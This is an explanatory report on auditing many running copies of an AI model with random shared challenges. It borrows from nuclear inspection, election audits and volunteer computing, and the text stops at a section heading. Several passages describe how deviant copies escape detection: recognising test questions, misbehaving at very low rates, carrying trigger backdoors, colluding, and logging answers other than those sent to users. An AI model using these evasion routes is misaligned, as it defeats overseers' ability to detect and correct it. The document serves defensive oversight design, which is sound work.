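# Shared random challenges for finding deviant copies of a deployed AI model

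## What a shared challenge is and what random checking can achieve

A shared random challenge is a test input that an overseer picks unpredictably and sends to many running copies of the same AI model to compare their answers. This lets the overseer look for a small number of copies that behave differently from the rest, or from what the developer specified, without examining everything that every copy does. Similar random checks were used before AI. Nuclear inspectors measure a random sample of the items that a plant has declared. Computer engineers test a distant device by sending it a random string and asking for a digest of its memory. In both cases, the inspected party cannot prepare for the check, so it cannot fix only the part that the inspector will see.

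A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which an operator can load on as many servers as it owns. A copy is one running instance, consisting of the weights in memory, the software that serves them, the prompt and the conversation history. Copies now run in very large groups. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents (copies that use tools and act over many steps) working on one problem at the same time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of roughly 7 million people on the tasks that models can handle, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate measures output rather than the number of copies, but it gives an idea of the scale.

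Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies and 20 of them are deviant, meaning they don't behave as specified. What it takes to find them depends a good deal on why they deviate.

### Four sources of deviance

Two copies with the same name can differ in much more than their weights. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing companies that host other developers' models, describes a served model by its family, version, numerical precision, serving and sampling settings, and interface behaviour. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, divides a served model into layers, from the supply of weights through the serving engine to prompt assembly.

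A copy may have different weights because someone tampered with the file, substituted a smaller model, or stored the numbers at lower precision to save money. It may have the right weights but run on software or hardware that is faulty or just different. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip, and InfoQ (2025) reported that several bugs in 2025 produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. A copy may also have the right weights and software but read different input from the others, such as an altered system prompt, a bad entry in its memory, or hostile instructions in a web page. Zhou and colleagues note that nothing in current models enforces a boundary between a developer's instructions and outside text, since both reach the model as one sequence of tokens.

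The remaining source is difficult to handle because all copies may be identical, and each may misbehave rarely or only when some condition holds. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports experiments in which models of the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 generation could take a prescribed action about once in 10,000 trials when the prompt contained something random to base the choice on, such as an identification number.

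An overseer can use several kinds of check against these. The classic method of remote attestation, which means checking a device from a distance, is to take a digest of its memory. *Remote Attestation* (2021) describes a protocol in which the verifier sends a random challenge, the device computes a digest of the memory region being checked, and the verifier compares this with known legitimate states. In a behavioural challenge, the overseer asks the model a question and examines the answer. In replay, the overseer recomputes a recorded output on trusted hardware from the same input and the same seed, the random value that fixes the model's sampling choices.

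| Source of deviance | Digest of memory | Challenge in a fresh session | Challenge in the running conversation | Replay of a recorded output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights | Visible | Visible if the answer changes | Visible if the answer changes | Visible |
| Different software or hardware | Visible only for software inside the digest | Visible if the answer changes | Visible if the answer changes | Visible if larger than normal numerical noise |
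| Different context | Invisible | Invisible, unless the altered prompt accompanies every request | Visible if the answer changes | Invisible without reading the record |
| Identical copy, rare or conditional misbehaviour | Invisible | Visible only if the occasion arises | Visible only if the occasion arises | Invisible without reading the record |

Replay misses some bad outputs. If hostile text in a copy's conversation history causes one, the trusted machine receives the same text and produces the same output, so the two match. A match establishes that this model produced this answer to this input, but someone must separately judge whether the answer was acceptable.

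If all copies are identical, there is no deviant minority to find, but any copy may occasionally give a bad answer. If each answer is bad with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *m* answers include at least one bad one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. When *p* is one in 10,000, asking each of 10,000 copies a single question turns up a bad answer 63% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000 answers. Bad behavior triggered by a hidden condition in the shared weights is harder to find, because every copy reacts to the condition in the same way, and so does any trusted run of those weights. Comparing their answers therefore reveals nothing, even when the challenge meets the condition.

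### The steps of a check

In a trustworthy check, the operator fixes its records before any question goes out: a list of all running copies, the version and prompt each should have, and the logs of what they have produced. It does this with a commitment, usually a hash, which is a short value computed from the data that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal them. If the operator saw the sample first, it could repair or retire the chosen copies. The list also has to be accurate. OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained version of the model in the middle of the Navier–Stokes effort, and a check against an outdated list would have flagged this ordinary upgrade as deviance.

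*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, describes a scheme in which devices on the data centre's network hash the traffic. The verifier at first receives only the hashes, then demands the underlying data for a random subset. *VeriLLM* (2025) applies the same idea to models that run on strangers' computers. It commits to the records of each computation before sampling them, at a reported overhead of about 1%.

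The overseer derives the challenges from a seed that neither side should be able to predict or steer. The seed could come from dice thrown in public or from a verifiable random function, which is a keyed function whose output outsiders cannot guess beforehand but can check afterwards. A published algorithm expands the seed into a choice of copies and a set of questions, so a third party can later confirm that the overseer did not pick its targets. But if the seed is public before the answers arrive, the operator can also work out the questions. The overseer can prevent this by mixing the public value with a secret it has already committed to, then revealing the secret once the answers are in.

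The copies should then receive the challenges through the same channel as ordinary requests. Wu and colleagues point out that unpredictability has a limited effect here. It prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance, but the host still reads the question on arrival and may recognise it as a test.

Comparing the answers is difficult because language models usually pick each word at random from a distribution, so two healthy copies can answer the same question differently. The overseer can either fix the sampling seed in every copy, so that healthy copies should produce nearly the same text, or repeat the question many times and compare the distributions of answers. The overseer compares each copy with either a reference, which is a trusted run of the model, or the answer that most copies give.

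Random checking leaves a list of outliers, but a mismatch alone does not prove cheating. It can come from deliberate evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or an error in the comparing software. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore proposes that both parties agree beforehand on an escalating series of disclosures that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The agreement collapses if the verifier treats every glitch as fraud, but a party can disguise cheating as a malfunction if the verifier excuses glitches too readily.

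### How much testing detection takes

Assume for the moment a perfect test, one that always exposes a deviant copy. A random sample of *n* copies out of *N* misses any particular deviant with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and it misses all *D* deviants with probability of about

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*D*.

Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann use this formula for nuclear material in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, in line with the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency. With 20 deviants among 10,000 copies, testing about 1,390 copies (14%) lowers the miss probability to 5%. The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary because it treats the deviants as if they escaped the sample independently of one another. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the exact calculation reduces the sample by at most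 three items in the cases that matter to nuclear inspectors.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on *D*, the number of deviants. If there are 200, about 150 tests are enough, but if there is only one, the overseer must test 9,500 copies. The overseer doesn't know *D* in advance, and neither do nuclear inspectors. The inspectors work out how many defective items would add up to a significant quantity of nuclear material, then choose a sample large enough to catch at least one if that many are missing or false. An overseer of AI copies would similarly have to decide how many deviants it would take, acting together, to do serious harm. If one would be enough, the overseer would have to test almost every copy.

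*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggested that inspectors examine a random sample of a developer's chips for traces of forbidden training runs. Large training runs occupy hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, so a serious violation leaves traces on many of them. An important difference is that a deployed model may have only one misbehaving copy.

Detecting at least one deviant also takes far fewer tests than finding them all. For a 95% chance that all 20 are in the sample, the overseer has to test about 9,974 copies, nearly every copy deployed. Detecting one may be enough if the deviants share a cause, since one confirmed case then leads investigators to the others.

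Real challenges often miss deviant copies. If one challenge exposes a deviant copy with probability *q*, then *k* independent challenges expose a particular deviant copy with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. When *q* is 0.1, it takes 29 challenges to have a 95% chance of exposing that copy. To have the same chance of exposing all 20 deviant copies, every copy must be given 57 challenges.

The value of *q* depends on the challenges as well as the deviant. *Trust from afar* tested altered versions of GPT-2, a small and old language model, and found that the choice of challenges mattered more than the kind of alteration. One version had a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It passed every ordinary type of challenge but failed the first question designed with triggers in mind. A deviant can also lower *q* itself. If it can tell tests from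 real use, it can bring *q* close to zero, and then repeating the challenges does not help.

False alarms also limit what random checking can achieve. If a challenge wrongly flags 1% of healthy copies, one round across the whole deployment flags about 100 of them, while with *q* = 0.1 it exposes two deviants on average. Running more challenges makes this worse if a single mismatch is enough to flag a copy. After 29 challenges, that rule flags 25% of the healthy copies, or about 2,500.

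Counting mismatches works better. Suppose that each copy answers 100 challenges, that healthy copies fail 1% of them and deviants 10%, and that the overseer flags any copy with six or more failures. The overseer will then flag about 19 of the 20 deviants and only five healthy copies. This requires a million answers. These figures hold only if a healthy copy's failures are independent. A copy on a slightly unusual chip may repeatedly fail the same type of question, and more questions of that type will then only reinforce the false flag.

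Lu and colleagues describe a more economical arrangement for nuclear material, in which inspectors take a cheap, imprecise measurement of a large sample and then an accurate, expensive one of a small sample. The accurate measurement is meant to catch diversions too small for the cheap one to detect. The equivalent for AI copies would be to give short challenges to thousands of copies and run full replay on a few dozen, including some drawn at random from all the copies, not just the flagged ones.

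### The price of sharing a challenge

These calculations treat the challenges as independent. The overseer could instead send the same question to all 10,000 copies. If the 20 deviants carry the same altered weights, they will tend to fail the same questions. In the extreme case they react identically, so the question exposes all of them or none, and the probability of detecting any deviant is *q*, or 10%. If each copy received its own question, the probability of exposing at least one deviant would be 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

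Under either design, a round uses 10,000 answers and exposes two deviants on average. But a shared round depends on a single question, so the chance of exposing at least one deviant is lower. The overseer needs 20 shared rounds to match one round of independent questions, and 29 to reach a 95% chance. Two independent rounds give 98.5%.

The size of this penalty depends on what made the copies deviant. If 20 copies have unrelated memory faults, they will fail different questions, so sharing a question doesn't reduce the chance of detection. If the 20 sit on four faulty servers, five to a server, and only those on the same server react alike, one shared question has a 34% chance of detecting at least one of them. The first copies to receive a shared question could also pass it on to the rest.

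In return, the overseer no longer needs to know the right answer. With 10,000 different questions, it must run a reference 10,000 times to learn what a healthy copy would have answered. With one question, it can compare the copies' answers with each other. The comparison is also more precise, because a hard or ambiguous question is equally hard for every copy. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gave different models the same source of randomness for their sampling as well as the same prompts, and reached the same conclusions as ordinary sampling with up to 75% fewer samples. An overseer could expect a similar gain only if it controls the sampling seed in each copy, because a shared prompt removes the variation between questions but not the randomness in sampling.

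As a compromise, the overseer can divide the copies at random into 100 groups of 100 and give each group its own question. Each copy's answer can still be compared with 99 others. The 20 deviants will land in about 18 different groups, so the chance that at least one reveals itself is about 85%, even if all of them would react alike to the same question. Most of the penalty therefore comes from giving every copy the same question, and sharing a question within smaller groups lowers the chance of detection very little.

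Comparing copies with one another reveals only disagreement, however the copies are grouped. If all 10,000 copies loaded the same corrupted file, or run under the same mistaken system prompt, they agree perfectly. Detecting a fault common to all copies requires an outside standard, either a reference or a specification against which somebody judges the answers. A reference does not help if the overseer built it from the same corrupted file.

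The method also depends on the deviants being few. The vote becomes uncertain as their number approaches half, and if 5,001 of 10,000 copies gave the same wrong answer, the overseer would flag the 4,999 healthy ones. In a small group, deviants can be the majority even when they are well under half of all copies. Five copies on one bad server would look normal if compared only with each other, which is a good reason to draw the groups at random.

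### Published schemes

No one appears to have published a trial of all these steps on the copies of a single developer's model. The closest designs come from decentralised networks, where volunteers or small firms serve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

*Trust, but verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for one such network, Gaia, that is close to a full shared challenge. Gaia groups its machines into domains, sometimes of more than 1,000, whose members all promise to run the same model with the same knowledge base. Approved validators ask every machine in a domain random questions from a set that the domain's owner supplies. They convert the answers into vectors that represent meaning, look for machines whose answers lie far from the others, and combine their findings every 12 hours. An outlier may lose its rewards, its place in the domain or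 its deposit. The scheme has no reference and assumes that most machines are honest.

The experiments were much smaller than the design. One compared three machines with different models, and the other compared two machines with the same model and different knowledge bases. Each machine answered each of 20 factual questions 25 times. Yuan and colleagues report that the distance between different models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the spread of answers within any one model.

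That ratio overstates how well the method separates models, because the formulas measure the distance between models over all 1,536 coordinates of a vector together but the scatter per coordinate. When both are measured the same way, a single answer from the most variable model lies about 0.24 from that model's own average, while the averages of different models lie 0.16 to 0.31 apart. Twenty-five repetitions reduce the uncertainty enough to tell such models apart, but one answer to one question might not be enough. The experiments also did not test a few deviants among many honest machines, or a machine that could adapt to a fixed set of questions.

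*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses independent challenges. A committee agrees in advance which machines to test and gives each a different question, so that machines cannot collude or reuse answers. The questions travel through an anonymous relay network, which hides the sender but not the wording. Every committee member has its own copy of the model and computes the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of the answer. Low scores reduce a machine's reputation, and the committee stops trusting a machine whose reputation falls below 0.4. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the standard, substitutes with 1 or 3 billion parameters could be clearly distinguished from it after the first round of 50 questions. Those substitutes differ greatly from the standard, and a copy with the right weights and a subtle alteration would be much harder to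 detect.

Most other work, including *Ventor-QTest* and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs* (2025), compares a single hosted service with a trusted reference. The latter warns that a host may spot unusual queries and send them to the genuine model. Wu and colleagues consider a pool in which a few replicas are bad, but a customer of such a service cannot choose which copy answers. If 20 of 10,000 copies are deviant and *q* is 0.1, a customer needs about 15,000 challenges for a 95% chance of exposing one. An overseer inside the company needs nearly as many, but can then retest any copy that raised an alarm. The customer cannot, and at a 1% false alarm rate will have about 150 false alarms mixed with about three real ones.

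An outsider also has little power to demand commitments. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that customers need a provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it.

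## Election audits: fixing the records before drawing the sample

Election officials in parts of the United States regularly follow the steps described above to audit paper ballots. They fix the records, generate a random seed in public, and only then draw a sample. In these risk-limiting audits, people read randomly chosen ballots by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the announced winner won. If it never does, officials count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. In *ALPHA*, Stark (2022) counted fifteen states whose laws authorised or required these audits.

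The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. "Outcome" means who won, not the exact tally, which is practically impossible to get right. With a limit of 5%, if the reported winner is wrong, the audit leads to a full hand count at least 95% of the time. Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues point out in *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) that the limit holds whatever caused the error, even a hacker who knew exactly how the audit would work. This is true only if the hacker must act before anyone knows which ballots the audit will draw.

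### Why the dice come last

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires each county to keep a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots are in each batch and box. On the tenth day after the election, the county finishes its count and computes a hash of the manifest and another of the cast vote records, which hold the machine's reading of each ballot. It uploads the files and their hashes to the state. On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting where randomly chosen members of the audience take turns rolling a ten-sided die at least 20 times. The digits form the seed used to select the ballots. Audit board members from different parties then check the seals on the boxes and retrieve those ballots.

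If the dice were rolled before the records were fixed, a dishonest official who knew which ballots the audit would fetch could leave their records alone and falsify any of the others, and the audit would find perfect agreement. Colorado rolls the dice after the upload, so anyone who falsifies a record beforehand risks having it drawn, and falsifying one afterwards changes the hash. The paper ballots need separate protection, because a hash of the records does not stop someone from swapping the sampled ballots to match them. Seals and custody logs help prevent this, and finishing the audit quickly leaves less time for it. In 2025 the counties finished two days after the draw, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025).

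Having several people roll the dice makes it hard for any one of them to manipulate the seed. In Pennsylvania, counties also uploaded their manifests before staff generated a 20-digit seed on a livestream, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*.

Pennsylvania also randomly picked the contest to audit, the race for state treasurer. Colorado's Secretary of State chooses contests by judgement and announces them on the Friday after the election, a week before the counties upload their records. Someone planning to falsify a minor local race could therefore learn before the upload that no risk limit would apply to it, although audit boards record every contest on the ballots they draw.

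The audit also assumes that the paper ballots are sound. Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* that an audit may be "mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

### When to stop counting

Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012) introduced BRAVO, the simplest widely used stopping rule, for ballot-polling audits, which need only the reported result and a random sample of ballots. Let *w* be the winner's reported share of the votes in a two-candidate race, and let α be the risk limit.

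1. Start with *T* = 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random, allowing repeats.
3. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, multiply *T* by 2*w*. If it shows a vote for the loser, multiply *T* by 2(1 − *w*).
4. Accept the result once *T* reaches 1/α. Until then keep drawing, or give up and count everything by hand.

With *w* = 0.6 and α = 5%, each vote for the winner multiplies *T* by 1.2, each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.8, and the audit stops when *T* reaches 20. Seventeen votes in a row for the winner would be enough. If the reported share is accurate, 150 ballots should contain about 90 votes for the winner and 60 for the loser, which brings *T* to 20.5. The average sample is also about 150 ballots, and *DiffSum* (Rivest, 2015) approximates it as 2 ln(1/α)/*m*², where *m* is the margin between the candidates, here 0.2.

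The rule limits the risk because *T* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the race was really a tie, the factors 1.2 and 0.8 are equally likely and average 1. Starting from 1, *T* then has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, and the chance is smaller if the reported winner actually lost. Stark derives this from Ville's inequality, which covers the whole sequence of draws at once, so auditors can check *T* after every ballot and stop as soon as it is high enough. Doing that with an ordinary significance test would push the error rate well above its stated level.

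BRAVO can require more ballots than necessary when the reported winner is correct but the reported share is wrong. If a candidate with a reported 60% really received 55%, *T* no longer tends to grow, and the audit may end in a needless hand count. Stark's ALPHA method re-estimates the share from the ballots already drawn, and in some examples it needs 100,000 times fewer ballots than BRAVO.

The same arithmetic could shorten the testing of AI copies. In the earlier example, healthy copies fail 1% of challenges and deviants fail 10%. A tester could start each copy with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for each pass and by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for each failure, clear the copy if its score reaches 20, and investigate it if the score falls to 1/2,000. This rule clears at most 5% of deviants and flags on average at most five of 10,000 healthy copies. That is about as accurate as giving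 every copy 100 challenges, but a healthy copy needs only about 43 on average, so the whole deployment needs roughly 430,000 answers instead of a million. As before, this assumes that a copy's failures are independent.

### What real audits have found

Georgia hand-counted 442 randomly selected batches of ballots from all 159 counties to audit the 2024 presidential election with a 5% risk limit. According to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024), 381 batches matched the original totals exactly, the other 61 were within the expected margin of error, and the audit confirmed the outcome.

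Colorado checks far fewer ballots because it uses comparison audits, in which people compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of that same ballot. If the audit finds no discrepancies, the method that Mohanty and colleagues describe needs about 2.1 × ln(1/α)/*m* ballots, where *m* is now measured as a share of all ballots cast. The 20-point race above would need 32 ballots instead of 150. For the statewide Republican presidential primary in 2024, the Colorado Secretary of State estimated a sample of 41 from 1,361,999 records at a 3% risk limit. A primary for governor with a margin of 3.74% required an estimated 195.

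The Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2024) shows that the audit board checked 131 of 458,224 ballot cards from the November 2024 general election. The board found no discrepancies in the audited contests and one in another contest. Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reported no discrepancies.

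Colorado has run these audits in every statewide election since 2017, and the state reports that none has found a discrepancy caused by the voting system "not working as intended". In the *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report*, the Colorado Secretary of State's voting systems team attributes discrepancies to causes such as audit boards entering the wrong choice or fetching the wrong ballot. The state's wording leaves room for another cause the team lists, a "voting system limitation", where the machine counts a vote that the voter had tried to correct. The team calls its explanations "not definitive". These audits check the machine's record against a human reading of the ballot, and some of the mismatches are the human readers' mistakes.

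These samples are small because the audits test only whether errors changed the winner, and most winners have a lead that would take thousands of wrong ballots to overturn. Looking for 20 deviants among 10,000 copies is more like auditing a race that would flip if 0.2% of ballots were wrong. Each switched vote moves the margin by two votes, so the margin in such a race is 0.4%. A comparison audit with a 5% risk limit would need about 1,560 ballots, which is close to the 1,390 copies calculated earlier. The small samples that work for most elections would be little help to an overseer who worries about a single deviant copy.

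### Inspecting a party that reacts

Game theorists study how an inspector should act when the other side plans around the inspections. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a contest between an inspector and an inspectee who may have an interest in violating an obligation and chooses strategically how to do it. The inspector first wants to deter violations. If one happens anyway, the inspector wants to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004).

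An inspector who can test only *n* of *N* copies should choose them at random, because always testing the same ones leaves the others free to misbehave. The inspection probabilities add up to *n*, so if some copies are tested with probability above *n*/*N*, others must be tested with probability below it, and an inspectee who knows the probabilities will deviate on those copies. When every copy could do equal harm, the inspector's best strategy against a single deviant is to test each copy with probability *n*/*N*.

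Suppose an operator gains *g* from an undetected violation and suffers a penalty *b* if the inspector detects it. The operator expects to gain from a violation only if (1 − *p*)*g* is larger than *pb*, where *p* is the probability of detection. The inspector therefore deters the operator once *p* reaches *g*/(*g* + *b*). The required sample sizes below assume 10,000 copies and a test that always exposes a deviant.

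| Penalty compared with the gain | Detection probability needed | Copies to test if one is deviant | Copies to test if 20 are deviant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10,000 | 9,981 |
| Equal | 50% | 5,000 | 341 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1,000 | 53 |
| 99 times | 1% | 100 | 6 |

Heavy penalties could thus make it practical to guard against even a single deviant, provided that the test flags violators more often than honest operators. If it flagged both equally often, the penalty would deter nobody. The inspectee must also have something to lose, as a company facing a fine does. Penalties cannot deter a faulty memory chip, and it is unclear what would deter a copy that will stop running at the end of its task anyway.

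Nuclear inspectors set their detection probability as a matter of policy. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed figures in 1977, as provisional guidelines, for four quantities: the amount of material that counts as significant, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability of detecting it, and the probability of a false alarm. The required detection probability also depends on whether inspectors will be able to check the material again. The IAEA requires a high probability for spent fuel about to go into dry storage casks, where it is difficult to reach again.

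To turn a detection probability into a sample size, inspectors must assume how the operator would cheat. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the usual assumption that all items in a group contain the same mass and that the operator empties as few as possible. If a group has 200 items of 1 kg each, the operator must empty eight to obtain 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium. Inspectors then need to sample about 50 items for a 90% chance of catching at least one that was emptied. If the operator can find four items of 2 kg and empty only those, inspectors need to sample about 88 for the same chance.

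AI copies vary in a similar way, because some can only answer questions while others can change code or move money. An overseer who bases the sample on the average copy may overestimate how many deviants it would take to do serious harm. The copies with the widest access need a higher chance of inspection.

### Ballots, copies and logs

An operator can commit to a list of its copies, with their weights and prompts, just as a county commits to its manifest, but it cannot commit in the same way to what a copy will answer. A marked ballot shows the same vote whether or not anyone draws it, while a copy answers after the draw, when it has seen the question, and may answer differently because it was drawn. If the 20 deviants in the earlier example recognise nine challenges in ten and answer those correctly, the chance that a sample of 1,390 copies exposes any of them falls from 95% to 24%, even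 if the draw is fair.

Logged outputs are much more like ballots. They exist before the draw, so a copy that learns it was selected can no longer change them, and the overseer can check a sample by replay. In principle, the overseer could also replay the entire log, the equivalent of a full hand count, whereas asking live copies more questions cannot show what they did earlier.

The party being checked usually writes the log, which is a weakness. Stark does not accept machine-marked ballots as a trustworthy record of what voters wanted, and Mohanty and colleagues mention a concern that an Indian voting machine could add a vote and print a matching slip while the voter was not looking. An AI operator could similarly send a user one answer and log another that a healthy copy produced. Independent devices that hash the network traffic, as in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, would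 make this harder. Users could also check the answers they received against the committed log.

The overseer also needs an independent count of the outputs, just as election auditors can check the number of ballots against the poll books. Some of the sampled entries may be missing. In the version of BRAVO that Mohanty and colleagues describe, a missing ballot counts as a vote for every losing candidate, so misplacing ballots cannot help to confirm a result. An overseer could likewise treat every log entry that the operator fails to produce as a failed check, so that the operator could not pass by deleting records.

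## Volunteer computing: checking work done on untrusted machines

Checking a logged output by replay takes trusted hardware, and an overseer may not have much of it. This problem is acute for volunteer computing projects, which send scientific calculations to strangers' home computers because they have little computing power of their own. They therefore cannot check the results by redoing the work.

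SETI@home, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, asked volunteers to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Each job contained 107 seconds of data from a narrow band of frequencies, and the volunteer's computer returned a list of the signals it found. According to the team's account, *SETI@home* (2025), some results were wrong because computers overheated or programs had bugs, and others because volunteers had hacked the software to collect credit, the points the project awarded for finished work.

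The team's next platform, BOINC, lets any scientist run such a project. It had about 700,000 active devices when Anderson described its design in *BOINC* (2019). *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), a paper from one of BOINC's projects, explains that BOINC treats everything except the project's own servers as unreliable, "even maliciously so".

### Sending each job to several machines

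BOINC's basic method is to send each job to two unrelated computers and accept the result if their results match. If they don't, the server sends the job to a third computer and continues until enough results match or it reaches a limit.

Suppose a fraction *f* of machines return wrong results, and all wrong results for a job are the same, which is the worst case. If the server accepts the first result that two machines agree on, it accepts a wrong one with probability 3*f*² − 2*f*³. Each job takes 2 + 2*f*(1 − *f*) computations on average. With 20 bad machines in 10,000, the server accepts about 12 wrong results per million jobs. If a fifth of the machines are bad, 10.4% of accepted results are wrong, and each job takes an average of 2.3 computations.

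Requiring more matching results greatly reduces the error rate when *f* is small. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* gives the error rate with *m* matching results as roughly (*cf*)^*m*, where *c* is between 1.7 and 4. But voting at least doubles the work, even when only a small improvement is needed. SETI@home lost half its computing power this way.

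Silaghi and colleagues point out that voting also assumes that machines go wrong independently. Colluding volunteers can agree on a wrong answer in advance. They can also compare the jobs they receive and falsify a result only when two of them hold the same job, so that the server always receives matching answers. If they control 20% of the machines and the server assigns jobs at random, they can falsify 4% of all results without being outvoted. Silaghi and colleagues propose a method for identifying colluders, which worked well in simulations where most machines were honest.

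Computers that run a job correctly may still return slightly different numbers, because their processors and mathematical libraries round differently. BOINC lets each project write its own test of whether two results are close enough. This doesn't work for many physical simulations, because tiny differences grow until the final results are completely different. For these, BOINC sorts computers into classes that produce identical results and sends all duplicates of a job to one class. Comparing the duplicates would then miss a fault shared by the whole class.

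### Spot checks and credibility

Sarmenta developed a method that takes less computation, for projects that can tolerate some errors. The server occasionally gives a volunteer's machine a job whose answer the server already has. If the machine returns a wrong answer, the server discards everything that machine has returned and bars it from the project. If a fraction *q* of jobs are checks, the computation takes 1/(1 − *q*) times as long, which is 11% longer when *q* is 10%.

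A saboteur who falsifies a fraction *s* of *n* jobs escapes with probability (1 − *qs*)^*n*. With *q* at 10%, someone who falsifies all of 50 jobs has a 0.5% chance of getting away with it. The most damaging plan is to falsify about 1/*q* of them, here ten, which succeeds 36% of the time. Even if every saboteur does this, the share of wrong results stays below

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/(*qne*),

where *e* is about 2.718. If a fifth of the workers are saboteurs, that is 1.8%, compared with 10.4% for voting with two matches, which costs twice as much.

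This low figure depends on discarding a saboteur's earlier results. If an AI copy has already sent money or deleted a file, exposing it later may not undo the harm. Spot-checking 10% of tasks misses a copy that misbehaves on just one task nine times out of ten.

The ban also has to last, because if saboteurs can rejoin under new names after every *l* jobs, the bound rises to roughly *f*/(*ql*). In the same example, with ten jobs per name, the bound is 20%, which is no better than having no checks. Operators start and stop AI copies all the time, so an overseer who kept a separate record for each conversation would have a similar problem.

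Sarmenta combined spot checks with voting in a credibility scheme. The server estimates the probability that each result is correct and sends the job to more workers until the estimate reaches a chosen threshold. If a worker falsifies results at a constant rate and has passed *k* checks, the probability that its next result is correct is at least 1 − *f*/((1 − *f*)*ke*), where *f* is the fraction of the original workers who were saboteurs. If *f* is one fifth, six passed checks give a credibility of 98.5%. That is too low for a threshold of 99.9%, but the server can accept a result that two such workers agree on, because the chance that it is wrong is about 0.02%.

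Sarmenta simulated 200 workers, a fifth of them saboteurs, over ten batches of 10,000 jobs. The credibility scheme reduced the error rate to one in a million while taking about three times as long as an unchecked computation. By extrapolation, voting alone would have taken more than 32 times as long. But the calculation treats two workers' errors as independent, and the errors of AI copies loaded from the same altered file would not be.

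### Ringers and the problem of recognition

Some volunteers skip the work rather than falsify results. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) considers projects that pay people for computing, which gives participants a reason to claim more work than they have done.

In a search for the password that produces a certain hash, the organiser gives each worker a share of the possible passwords to try. Since very few shares contain the right one, a worker who reports "not found" without looking will nearly always be correct. To catch such workers, the organiser secretly picks a few passwords from each worker's share, computes their hashes, and puts these hashes, called ringers, in a list with the real target. The worker must report every password that matches any hash on the list.

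A worker who searches a fraction *x* of the share finds all *r* ringers with probability *x*^*r*. With ten ringers, a worker who skips a tenth of the search passes 35% of the time, and one who skips half passes about 0.1% of the time. The organiser computes only ten extra hashes per share, which may contain millions of passwords, but the worker must compare each attempt with more hashes. A worker who knew there were ten ringers could still stop after finding the tenth. The organiser can prevent this by adding false ringers that match nothing in the share, so the worker never knows whether any real ones remain.

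Ringers work because a hash looks the same whether its password came from the organiser or from the real target. Spot checks must likewise look the same as real jobs, because a saboteur that can recognise them can do those jobs honestly and falsify all the others. In the earlier example, a saboteur that recognises nine checks in ten lowers the effective check rate from 10% to 1%. If it falsifies every job out of 50 that it doesn't recognise as a check, its chance of escaping detection rises from 0.5% to about 60%.

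Convincing checks are hard to produce for most kinds of work. The SETI@home team tested its software on artificial recordings that contained a known signal in random noise. A volunteer might be able to tell these from real recordings, some of which contain interference from human transmitters. A project could instead reuse real jobs that it has already verified, but colluding volunteers could compare their jobs and notice that several of them had received the same one. An overseer who sends one shared challenge to every AI copy faces an extreme form of this risk, because the challenge may be the only request that all the copies receive.

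A check also reveals little if the right answer is easy to guess. Anderson's example is testing whether numbers are prime, where a cheat could always return the most common answer and usually get credit. The remedy is to make the program also return something that depends on its intermediate results. Similarly, an overseer learns little from a yes-or-no question that almost any model would answer correctly. The probabilities the model assigned to each word would be much harder to guess.

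### Machines with a good record

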